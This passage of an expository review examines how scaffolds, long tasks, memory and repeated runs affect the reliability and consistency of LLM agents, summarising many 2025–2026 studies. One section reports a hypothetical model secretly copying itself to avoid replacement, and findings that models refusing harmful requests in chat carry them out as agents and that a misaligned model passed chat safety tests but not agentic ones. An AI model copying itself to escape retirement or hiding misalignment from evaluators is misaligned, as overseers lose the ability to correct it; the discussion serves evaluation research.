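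DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well between scaffolds. Yet its DeepSWE scores vary by almost nine percentage points between scaffolds, which is large compared with the differences between competing models. In DeepSeek's own comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0 and Kimi K3 scored 67.5. DeepSeek's model would be slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 with mini-SWE and behind Kimi K3 with OpenCode. These scores are averages. DeepSeek ran each DeepSWE task eight times, enough to calculate pass^8 for every scaffold, but did not publish it.

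DeepSeek credits the transfer to the variety of tools and formats in the model's training. A controlled experiment in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits that explanation. Small models that practised each task in two different scaffolds scored 1.8 to 5.9 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models that practised each task twice in the same scaffold. The advantage was smaller but remained when the researchers tested the models in Claude Code. Training therefore partly determines how much an agent's performance depends on its scaffold, and developers may be able to reduce that dependence without changing the scaffold.

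### Predicting an agent from its model's answers

If moving between scaffolds changes behaviour, removing the scaffold may change it more. Safety questionnaires test models without a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise the assumption, which they call "Scaffold-generalization", that a bare model's answers carry over to agents.

They illustrate the gap with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model is told that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it will. An agent in the same situation would get a stream of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. Nobody would ask it a question or suggest making a copy, so it would have to notice the threat and come up with the idea of copying itself.

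The most relevant evidence they cite is on harmful requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse such requests in a chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found the same with agents that use a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a misaligned model given standard safety training behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. This evidence is indirect, because refusing a request is different from predicting one's own behaviour in a questionnaire.

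Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite gains in ability. With one scaffold, 59.1% of the machine-learning solutions by OpenAI's o1-preview beat the median human, up from 13.6%. This shows that scaffolds can have large effects, but a model can become better at machine learning without its stated values becoming less predictive of its behavior.

This evidence undermines predictions from the bare model, but it doesn't show that agents are erratic, because a scaffold could shift behaviour in a regular way. If an agent carried out every harmful request that its model refuses in a chat, anyone who had tested the agent could predict what it would do. Testers therefore have a reason to examine the agent in the scaffold it will use. That may not be enough for a model sold through an API, because customers can put it into scaffolds that its developer has never seen.

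### Experiments that measure variation directly

Few comparisons of scaffolds include enough repeated runs to measure variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reviews studies that change the whole scaffold but keep the model fixed, and notes that all of them ran each combination only once or twice.

*AutoSaddler* (2026) is a partial exception. It tests programs that rewrite a scaffold to improve its score, and reports the spread over three runs on 112 scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark for agents. The original handwritten scaffold scored 51.5 ± 4.9. Two scaffolds produced by one of the programs, Meta-Harness, scored 51.5 ± 5.2 and 51.2 ± 2.2.

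The last scaffold's scores were no better on average but varied less than half as much. Three runs are far too few to establish that this scaffold is less variable, because a difference this large would appear about one time in three even if all the scaffolds were equally variable. The spread also describes only the overall score, which can stay the same while individual scenarios switch between success and failure.

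*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) provides more informative evidence by testing such rewritten scaffolds with many attempts per task. On text classification, HotpotQA and AppWorld, they had a clear advantage over the original scaffolds when the agent had one attempt, but the advantage shrank when it had 64 or 128. The original agents could therefore already solve many of the extra tasks occasionally, and the new scaffolds made them succeed more often. This is *reducing* in the sense used for the refund agent, and it matches Perrier and Bennett's description of what scaffolds can do. Whether a single run's outcome also became easier to predict depends on where the success rates ended up.

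Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models revised their own scaffolds for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and gained 2.8 points on average, with an interval from −1.1 to 7.0, so the true effect could be zero. Scores rose on thirteen of the twenty games and fell by as much as 15 points on the other seven.

Evidence on prompt sensitivity is even scarcer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding by Mahmud and colleagues that the model that handles reworded tasks best in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold does not necessarily do so in the OpenCode scaffold. If that holds more widely, researchers would need to repeat tests of a model's sensitivity to wording for each scaffold.

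The most direct experiment is in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). Its scaffold keeps a list of the steps in a job and uses a matching program to work out which step a request refers to. A gate then tells the agent whether that step is already done or not yet allowed. The researchers had a separate model reword all the requests. The program sometimes matched a reworded request to the wrong step, so the gate reported a step as done when it wasn't, and the agent followed the gate and skipped it. When the same agent read the same rewording in the plain transcript, it understood the request correctly.

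Here the scaffold made the agent more sensitive to wording than the model was without it, because of the matching program. Ordinary code protects an agent from changes in wording only if the code does not have to interpret that wording. A refund tool can read the delivery date from the shop's database however the customer words the request, but a filter that searches the message for the word "refund" would miss "can I get my money back?"

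## Studies of drift over long tasks and of memory

Most experiments on scaffold components score an agent once, at the end of a fairly short task, so they cannot show whether its behaviour changed during the task. Studying drift requires following an agent through many turns or several sessions.

### Why accuracy falls as a task goes on

The usual calculation for a long task assumes that an agent is as likely to get step 100 right as step 1. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

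Five of the seven models tested were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model that had a 99% chance of getting each turn right would have had an 86% chance.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall did not come from errors carried over from earlier turns.

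Accuracy may fall over a long task because longer inputs are harder to use, or because a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. When all the earlier replies were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a wrong total is a likely continuation of a list of wrong totals.

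The larger models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors.

Self-conditioning can turn run-to-run variation into drift. Suppose a customer is returning twelve items, and the refund agent miscounts the days for the second item in some runs but not in others. In the runs where it miscounts, the agent is then more likely to make mistakes on the remaining ten items, even though their records are the same in every run.

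#### Models that reason before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to get answers right rather than to continue a text plausibly. It may also be because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently.

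Simpler remedies were less effective. Models without this training still self-conditioned when prompted to write out their steps, and prompting them to check their answers solved only part of the problem. Deleting earlier turns from the input did help.

These results suggest that this form of drift is not a permanent property of language models. Self-conditioning may matter less for agents built on models that always reason, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. However, the researchers tested the effect of reasoning only on Qwen3 models doing the adding task. They also report self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, including WebShop, a simulated online shop, where agents can go wrong in many more ways.

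Reasoning also let models do much more in one reply. Without writing out any steps, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, both with at least 80% accuracy.

### Whether long runs fail in the same way each time

A falling success rate does not show whether an agent makes the same mistake on every run or a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running a model repeatedly on the same task and splitting its error into bias and variance. The model stays fixed, unlike in the statistical trade-off that Perrier and Bennett cite. Bias is the part of the error that comes from the model's average behaviour being wrong, and variance is the part that comes from individual runs differing from that average. They define *error-incoherence*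 as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, safety questionnaires and SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software. Incoherence was higher on all of them when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

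This measure is a share of the error, not an amount of variation, so it is easy to misread. On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded a 1 for each software test the agent's code passed and a 0 for each it failed, then averaged the squared distance from a perfect record.

| Share of runs that pass | Total error | Part from bias | Part from variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
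| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

With one test, incoherence equals the pass rate. The agents in the first and third rows vary equally from run to run, but the better one has nine times the incoherence. Incoherence can therefore rise without an agent becoming less predictable.

Another comparison avoids most of this difficulty. Hägele and colleagues split each task's runs at the median length. The longer runs were more incoherent, although the two groups had similar average scores. If the total error is about the same, a larger share from variance means that the runs really do differ more.

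Even so, long runs and incoherence may have a common cause. For example, an agent that misreads a bug report may take many extra actions and also reach an unusual result. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell, though by much less than the difference between naturally long and short runs. On this evidence, developers have no reason to make an agent think less. Combining several answers also reduced incoherence.

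Hägele and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as coherent as smaller models or less so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers predict that future AI failures will sometimes look like industrial accidents, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction is a long extrapolation from models with at most 32 billion parameters and commercial models from 2025. The measurements do establish that training a model to reason did not make its errors consistent, even though it removed self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' test.

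### Measuring whether an agent stays the same

In *Agent Identity Evals* (July 2025), Perrier and Bennett treat drift as a loss of identity and propose five scores to measure it, each between 0 and 1.

| Measure | How a tester obtains the score |
|---|---|
| Identifiability | Start the agent many times and count how often it gives its intended name and role |
| Continuity | Mention facts early in a session and count how many the agent recalls later |
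| Consistency | Ask the same question in different words and count how many pairs of answers match |
| Persistence | Compare the agent's descriptions of itself and its goals in successive sessions |
| Recovery | Mislead the agent, correct it, and measure how far its answers return to the original |

Perrier and Bennett tried out these measures on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing agents with invented jobs, such as a technical support adviser. With tools on, including a simple notepad, the agent had perfect recall within a session. But its descriptions of itself moved away from the original more erratically than with tools off, jumping sharply at points where it had probably used a tool or its memory. If this result is reliable, a component that helps an agent remember facts can make other parts of its behaviour less stable.

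The identifiability score was zero in all five experiments. The consistency score was zero in the experiment on paraphrased questions, whether the agent answered directly or was prompted to show its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting).

The consistency score of zero probably reflects the scoring method more than the agent's behavior. One example pairs "What is the capital of France?" with "Name France's capital city." GPT-4o-mini is very unlikely to have contradicted itself on every pair of questions this easy, but a strict comparison could count "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as different answers. Perrier and Bennett suggest relaxing the identifiability score, and they acknowledge that measuring the distance between two texts can miss whether they agree.

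The experiments also had little independent checking. GPT-4o-mini wrote the agent's profile, played the agent, scored its answers, wrote the ideal plan for a later planning task and compared the agent's plans with that ideal. A model judging its own work may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, or give a good plan a low score for differing from its own. Every identity score in the published table is either 0 or 1, with no margin of error, although the design calls for 30 to 50 trials per condition. The experiments show how to apply the measures but establish very little about how stable agents are in general.

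#### Knowing a fact and using it

In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested newer models in August and September 2026. They gave each agent a file describing an invented identity, including its name, its mission, its "parent" (the identity it descended from) and how it should address its human collaborator. The scaffold loaded this file at the start of every conversation. They paired each of sixteen identities with each of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol), making 48 agents.

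All 48 agents named the parent when asked for it directly. Only one mentioned the parent when they were asked to write four sentences about who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator. In these descriptions, only 14 agents gave their own name, while 39 included the label of the software they ran in.

In a follow-up with eight identities and one model, Zhao and Zhao replaced the vague phrases in the question with the exact names of the fields, such as "your direct identity parent". Seven of the eight agents then gave all three of their own name, the parent's name and the correct form of address, up from none. Changing the software's label in the startup text raised the number of agents that gave their own name from one to seven, but still none mentioned the parent.

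The facts were in the input every time, so storage did not fail. How the agent used them depended on the wording of the question and on other text in the scaffold, which is prompt sensitivity. Leaving out the parent may not have been a mistake, because "where you come from" is a vague request, and Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that they did not settle which facts a natural answer should include. They also took only one answer per condition and compared newly started agents rather than following one agent over time, so the experiment did not measure run-to-run variation or slow drift.

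To check the scoring, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 grade the same 768 answers on a five-point scale. The two models gave the same grade only 48% of the time, and Claude's average for the main score was 12.5 percentage points lower. A tester who changed judge models between two sessions could mistake a difference of this size for drift.

### Memory as a remedy and a cause

Memory counters drift by putting lost facts back into the model's input. Suppose a summary of the conversation leaves out the promise of free return postage. The refund agent can still keep that promise if it saved a note about it and the scaffold inserts the note before the refund. The note and the refund policy may need to be in the input together, according to Perrier and Bennett's co-instantiation theorem. The note also has to be correct, complete and up to date, and the model has to act on it.

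*Agent Identity Evals* contains an early sign that retrieval memory can make an agent's plans worse. One agent began its second session with information retrieved from the first, while another restarted with only its original profile. Both scored perfectly on persistence, but the agent with memory chose less suitable tools in its plans and described their use less well. Perrier and Bennett call this result counterintuitive and have no explanation for it.

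The perfect scores are weak evidence that either agent remembered anything. The persistence formula divides the difference between successive self-descriptions by the largest difference between any two of them. With only two sessions, the two differences are equal, so identical descriptions score 1 and anything else scores close to 0. An agent that restarts from the same profile may describe itself in the same words without retaining anything from the previous session. The finding that plans were poorer comes from the same small experiment, with the same model as judge.

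#### Outdated memories

Better evidence comes from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents notice that something they have stored is no longer true. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions having broken a leg. The agent has to infer that the user has stopped cycling to work.

The test has 400 such cases. In half of them, the new information concerns the same fact as the old, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, the change has a knock-on effect, as with the broken leg. Chao and colleagues hid the two relevant conversations among 48 others, for a total of about 150,000 tokens. They then asked three kinds of question:

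- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a question with a false premise, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- an ordinary request that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for the week.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of correct responses, first for changes to the same fact and then for knock-on changes. The last two systems are memory modules running on GPT-4o-mini.

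| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

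Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, recognised about four in five of the changes when asked about them directly. But when a question was worded as if the old fact were still true, the model usually answered as if it were. This matters in practice because customers often make such assumptions in their requests. A customer who has moved house might ask the refund agent to send the replacement "to my usual address".

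Adding a memory module did not reliably help. Chao and colleagues tested five existing modules, and only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini without one. The comparison somewhat favoured the model without a module. Its context window was too short for the full history, so the researchers removed some of the irrelevant conversations but always kept the two relevant ones.

For the direct and false-premise questions, LightMem's search returned the new information 77.5% of the time. When it did, the agent still responded wrongly to 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise ones. When new information arrived, the module often found the outdated entry among its closest matches, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. The store then held both the old and new facts, and the old one usually came first in the search results for both kinds of question.

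Some of the cases are debatable. In one, the user finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the agent is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, though the user could be travelling. Language models wrote the cases and people reviewed them. A model also judged the responses, and it agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time.

#### Deciding what is still true

CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, deals with conflicts when information arrives rather than when someone asks a question. After each conversation, a model looks for stored facts that the new information might affect, including indirectly. It marks each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. The scaffold then bases the answer to any question only on facts marked valid, and blocks premises that rely on outdated ones.

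With this change, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, with large gains on both direct questions and questions with a false premise. It still handled only 32% and 43% of the ordinary requests correctly, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without a memory module. Removing an outdated fact prevents one kind of mistake, but the model still has to apply the new fact when nobody mentions it. CUPMEM can also track only the kinds of fact its designers listed in advance, and it cost about $0.37 per case, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. A model does the marking, so a wrong mark could hide a fact that is still true.

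#### Repeating the same calls

Chao and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain their results. They gave two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-9B, the same 20 cases of each type five times. The models' overall scores had standard deviations of only 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points, and the main findings held in every run. For example, the models failed nearly every case with a false premise.

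Scores on single kinds of question were less steady. On one set of cases, Qwen3.5-9B handled 18.0% of ordinary requests correctly, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The standard deviation would have been zero if the model had succeeded on the same cases every time, and about 8.6 points if every case had the same 18% chance of success. So unless the judge was inconsistent, the model's success on some cases changed from run to run, even though the overall result was stable. A user whose outdated address is one of those cases would get the right answer only some of the time.

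#### Copied mistakes

STALE tests facts that were true when the agent stored them, but an agent can also store something that was never true. Suppose the refund agent miscounts and saves a note that the kettle arrived 31 days ago. Every later session that retrieves the note starts from the same error, so a chance mistake in one run becomes a consistent one. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that such notes could also make further mistakes more likely, at least for models that do not reason first. This is an inference, because Sinha and colleagues put errors in the conversation history rather than in a memory store.

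Deleting the history, which reduced self-conditioning in their experiment, would remove the agent's promises along with its mistakes. A scaffold can partly avoid this problem by discarding the agent's calculations and reading facts from a reliable record each time. For example, the delivery date is in the shop's database, so the agent doesn't need to keep a note of it. But the promise of free postage appears only in the agent's own messages, unless the designers provide a tool for recording promises and the model uses it.

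## Tests that repeat or reword the same task

Few of the experiments on scaffold components and memory ran an agent often enough on each task to show how much its behaviour varies. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed a study to measure this variation. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, often in several steps. The other is the airline part of τ-bench. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

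All the agents had a scaffold. On τ-bench it was a plain tool-calling loop, and on GAIA it was a loop in which the model reasons before each action. The team used only one scaffold per benchmark, so the results show how unpredictable the agents were with scaffolds but not how much the scaffolds had reduced unpredictability. The researchers acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results, and they plan to test Claude Code and Codex.

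Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which removes the random draws but not the variation caused by server load. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each, with simulated tool failures, and with altered data formats, such as renamed fields or different ways of writing dates.

### Scoring consistency apart from success

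An agent's pass^k falls when the agent fails more often and when its results vary more. *Outcome consistency* measures only the variation. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over tasks. At *p* = 0.9 the score is 0.64, and at *p* = 0.5 it is 0.

Two independent runs have the same result with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the score is twice that probability minus one. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore scores 0, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

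| Chance of success in one run | Chance that two runs agree | Outcome consistency | Average estimate from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The last column differs from the one before it because testers have to estimate *p*. In only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time will often succeed four or five times by luck and look more consistent than it is. The published scores therefore slightly overstate the agents' consistency. An earlier version of the paper also contained a mistake in this calculation, so that version's consistency figures are best ignored.

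Two further scores compare the actions in each pair of runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. The second compares their order. It counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, then the customer, and then refunds the card, but in another run it looks up the customer first. Both runs contain the same actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements in a sequence of three, so the second score is one third.

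The team also measured how much the cost, time and number of calls varied. If the standard deviation of each is half its average, the score is e^−0.5, or about 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues say this score covers only successful runs, but the definitions on Princeton's results website do not include this restriction. Including failed runs could lower the score considerably, because a failed run costs little if the agent gives up early and a lot if it gets lost.

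### Small gains over two years

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents often failed on some runs of a task they could solve, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more.

The researchers also calculated an overall reliability score, which averages consistency, tolerance of changed conditions, and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while success rates rose steadily on both.

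These figures may understate the progress. The team had to run reasoning models at their default temperature but ran the older models without reasoning at zero, which puts many of the newer models at a disadvantage on consistency. The overall score also includes tolerance of tool failures and format changes, on which most models were already near the maximum. A higher success rate can also lower consistency, as when the refund agent's success rate on damaged goods rose from 5% to 50%. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on the hard questions than on the easy ones, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

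One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will follow once models are capable enough. The formula for outcome consistency partly supports this. An agent with an average success rate of *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)², so its score is at least 0.81 at 95% success, but the minimum drops to 0.36 at 80% and 0.04 at 60%. Rabanser and colleagues reply that models are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and that benchmark designers keep writing harder ones. The second point matters less for a shop whose requests stay the same from year to year.

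The agents also chose similar types of action in each run but took them in varying order. The researchers call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a sign of weak planning. Some gap between the two scores is inevitable, however, because runs that follow the same order must contain the same actions, but runs with the same actions can follow different orders. For any pair of runs, the score for types of action can therefore never be lower than the score for order, so only the size of the gap is informative. A different order may also be harmless, as when the refund agent swaps its two lookups.

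### Tool failures and rewordings

Most models tolerated simulated tool failures well, but few of these failures reached the agent. The test software introduced a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of calls. In the published code, the software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so about 2% of calls returned an error. An agent that made ten calls would meet at least one such error in about 19% of runs.

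A few lines of retry code kept about nine in ten faults from reaching the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models cope with frequent errors, but better evidence that retrying, a standard scaffold technique, works.

Agents had more trouble with reworded tasks. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. On τ-bench, the simulated customer also used the same style for the rest of the conversation. The score is the success rate on reworded tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9.

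These scores varied widely between models. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost very little, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much freedom the tasks leave the agent. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of the request usually leads to the same tool calls. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may run a different search and base every later step on the results. If this is right, designers can make an agent less sensitive to wording by limiting its actions, without changing the model.

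Dividing one average by another can hide changes in individual tasks. If a rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the score is still 1, although the agent now behaves differently on twenty tasks. The limit of 1 can also make an agent look sensitive to wording when it is not. Chance losses on the reworded tasks lower the score, but chance gains cannot raise it above 1, so an agent that wording does not affect would still average slightly below 1.

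### Whether an agent can tell which runs failed

Variation would matter less if an agent could report which of its results were doubtful, because a scaffold could then send those to a person and accept the rest. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.

Such ratings can be good in two ways. They are *calibrated* if, for example, the agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks it rates at 70. They *discriminate* if successful runs get higher ratings than failed ones. Suppose the refund agent handles 70% of cases correctly and rates every case at 70. Its ratings are perfectly calibrated, but the shop's staff can't tell from them which cases to check.

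Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same or got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, accepting only the most confident results gave a success rate hardly better than accepting results at random, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it helped modestly. Designers who want to catch bad runs therefore have little reason to rely on an agent's own confidence rating in this setting, and checking the result itself looks safer.

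Removing the 24 faulty airline tasks improved calibration a great deal. An agent looks overconfident when it solves a task correctly but a wrong answer key marks it as failed. Consistency and tolerance of changes did not reliably improve, which is plausible because a wrong answer key can make an agent fail the same task every time. The low consistency scores are therefore unlikely to be caused by faulty tasks.

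### Same tools, different words

In the Princeton tests, the agent's surroundings could vary as well as the agent, since web pages can change between runs and a simulated customer can phrase things differently. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removed this variation by using ten simulated tools that always give the same output for the same input. Six models did 19 office tasks ten times each, or 1,140 runs in total. One task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. The temperature was 1.0, so the results include variation from ordinary sampling.

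Using the same kind of calculation as the Princeton score for order, Yagubyan found that the sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 across runs. The arguments, the values the model fills in for each call, had an average similarity of 0.69. The final replies to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of cases.

| Type of task | Similarity of tool sequence | Similarity of arguments |
|---|---|---|
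| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finding information | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow," lowered the similarity of arguments more clearly than the choice of model did. Yagubyan advises developers to clarify their instructions before paying for a better model. That is sensible when the developer writes the task, but a shop cannot control how its customers word their requests.

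These results seem to conflict with the Princeton finding that agents vary the order of their actions, most likely because Yagubyan's tasks were short. The easy tasks took an average of 1.9 tool calls and the hard ones 3.0, which leaves little room for a different order. The short tasks also weaken the study's finding that 60% of first differences between runs occur in the first two steps, since many runs had hardly any later steps in which to differ. Checking only the first two calls, as Yagubyan recommends, could miss much more in an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

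#### Which differences led to failure

Yagubyan scored every run as correct or incorrect and compared combinations of model and task to see which kind of variation was related to success. In the combinations with the most similar tool sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in those with the least similar sequences. The similarity of tool arguments had no clear relationship with success (the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be due to chance).

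This is consistent with how a tool's interface can mask harmless variation. A contact search that ignores capital letters returns the same record for "Alice" and "alice". The refund agent might explain its decision differently in ten runs, but if the refund tool accepts only an order number and a destination, all ten runs can leave the same entry in the shop's records. The interface doesn't stop the model from calling the store-credit tool instead, because that request is as well formed as a card refund, and the log looks just as orderly.

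The percentages are weaker evidence for this pattern than they appear. Yagubyan's scoring rules mark a run as incorrect if it omits a required tool, so part of the link between tool sequence and success comes from how success is defined. Difficult tasks may also make agents vary more and fail more, without either causing the other. The study compares tasks and models rather than good and bad runs of the same task, so it does not test Yagubyan's proposal to flag any run that departs from a reference sequence.

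The finding about arguments also holds only on average. The score is the number of values that two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. If two calls to an email tool have the same recipient and subject but differently worded messages, they share two values out of four and score 0.5. Two calls that differ only in the recipient also score 0.5. Most differences in Yagubyan's tasks were probably harmless, like the reworded message, and they could easily outnumber the few that matter. For an agent that handles money, a tester would do better to compare the amount and the account separately from the free text.

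### More runs do not replace more tasks

Repeating a task shows how an agent varies on that task, but not how it would do on others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a tester runs each of *M* tasks *N* times and wants to estimate an agent's average success rate on all tasks of that kind. The variance of the estimate is

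(*D* + *R*/*N*) / *M*,

where *D* is the variance of the agent's success probability between tasks, and *R* is the average over tasks of *p*(1 − *p*), the run-to-run variance. More runs shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

For the 26 airline tasks, suppose an agent's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that *D* is 1/12 and *R* is 1/6. With five runs per task, the standard error of the average is about 6.7 percentage points, and no number of extra runs could lower it below about 5.7. With 165 tasks, as on GAIA, five runs per task would lower it to about 2.7 points.

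A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, this mistake produced a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3. An error like this can make a small difference between two agents or two scaffolds look conclusive. The correction does not apply if the tester only cares about the tasks in the test. For example, a shop that tests an agent on its twenty most common requests can make its estimate for those requests more precise by repeating them.

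Milletarì and Kundu also show how repeated runs can reveal the kind of improvement a model has made. They compared Qwen-3.8-27b's results on 507 simulated business tasks before and after further training by reinforcement learning. In the banking support tasks, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. Across all the tasks, the chance of at least one success in five or twenty attempts hardly changed, while the estimated chance of succeeding every time rose. The training had mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes. Rewritten scaffolds had a similar effect in the experiments on text classification, HotpotQA and AppWorld, so developers can reduce this sort of variation by changing either the model or the scaffold.

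The improvement was uneven. The success rate rose on 291 of the tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of these changes were noise, but 164 were larger than the usual margin of error. Staff who had learned where the old agent tended to fail would have had to relearn some of this, even though the new agent was more reliable on average.

### Is sensitivity to wording real?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported effect of rewording to scoring methods. A strict text comparison can mark a right answer wrong because of its phrasing, which probably explains the consistency score of zero in *Agent Identity Evals*. If a chatty question gets a chattier reply, such a test records a drop in accuracy. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the sensitivity as a property of the models, which is the more common view. It introduces a collection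 of slightly altered prompts and reports that models can write new versions of a prompt but cannot judge which will work best.

Yagubyan found that the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order. A tester who compared only the final replies would wrongly conclude that the agents almost never did the same thing twice.

The Princeton results partly fit *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). Rewording lowered scores more on GAIA, which requires an exact match after some allowance for formatting, than on τ-bench, which checks only the database. A casual question may have led some agents to answer in a form that GAIA's scoring program rejected. But the pattern also fits the explanation Rabanser and colleagues give, that GAIA leaves an agent more room to go wrong. Having people check the saved GAIA answers for meaning would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers do not report doing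 so.

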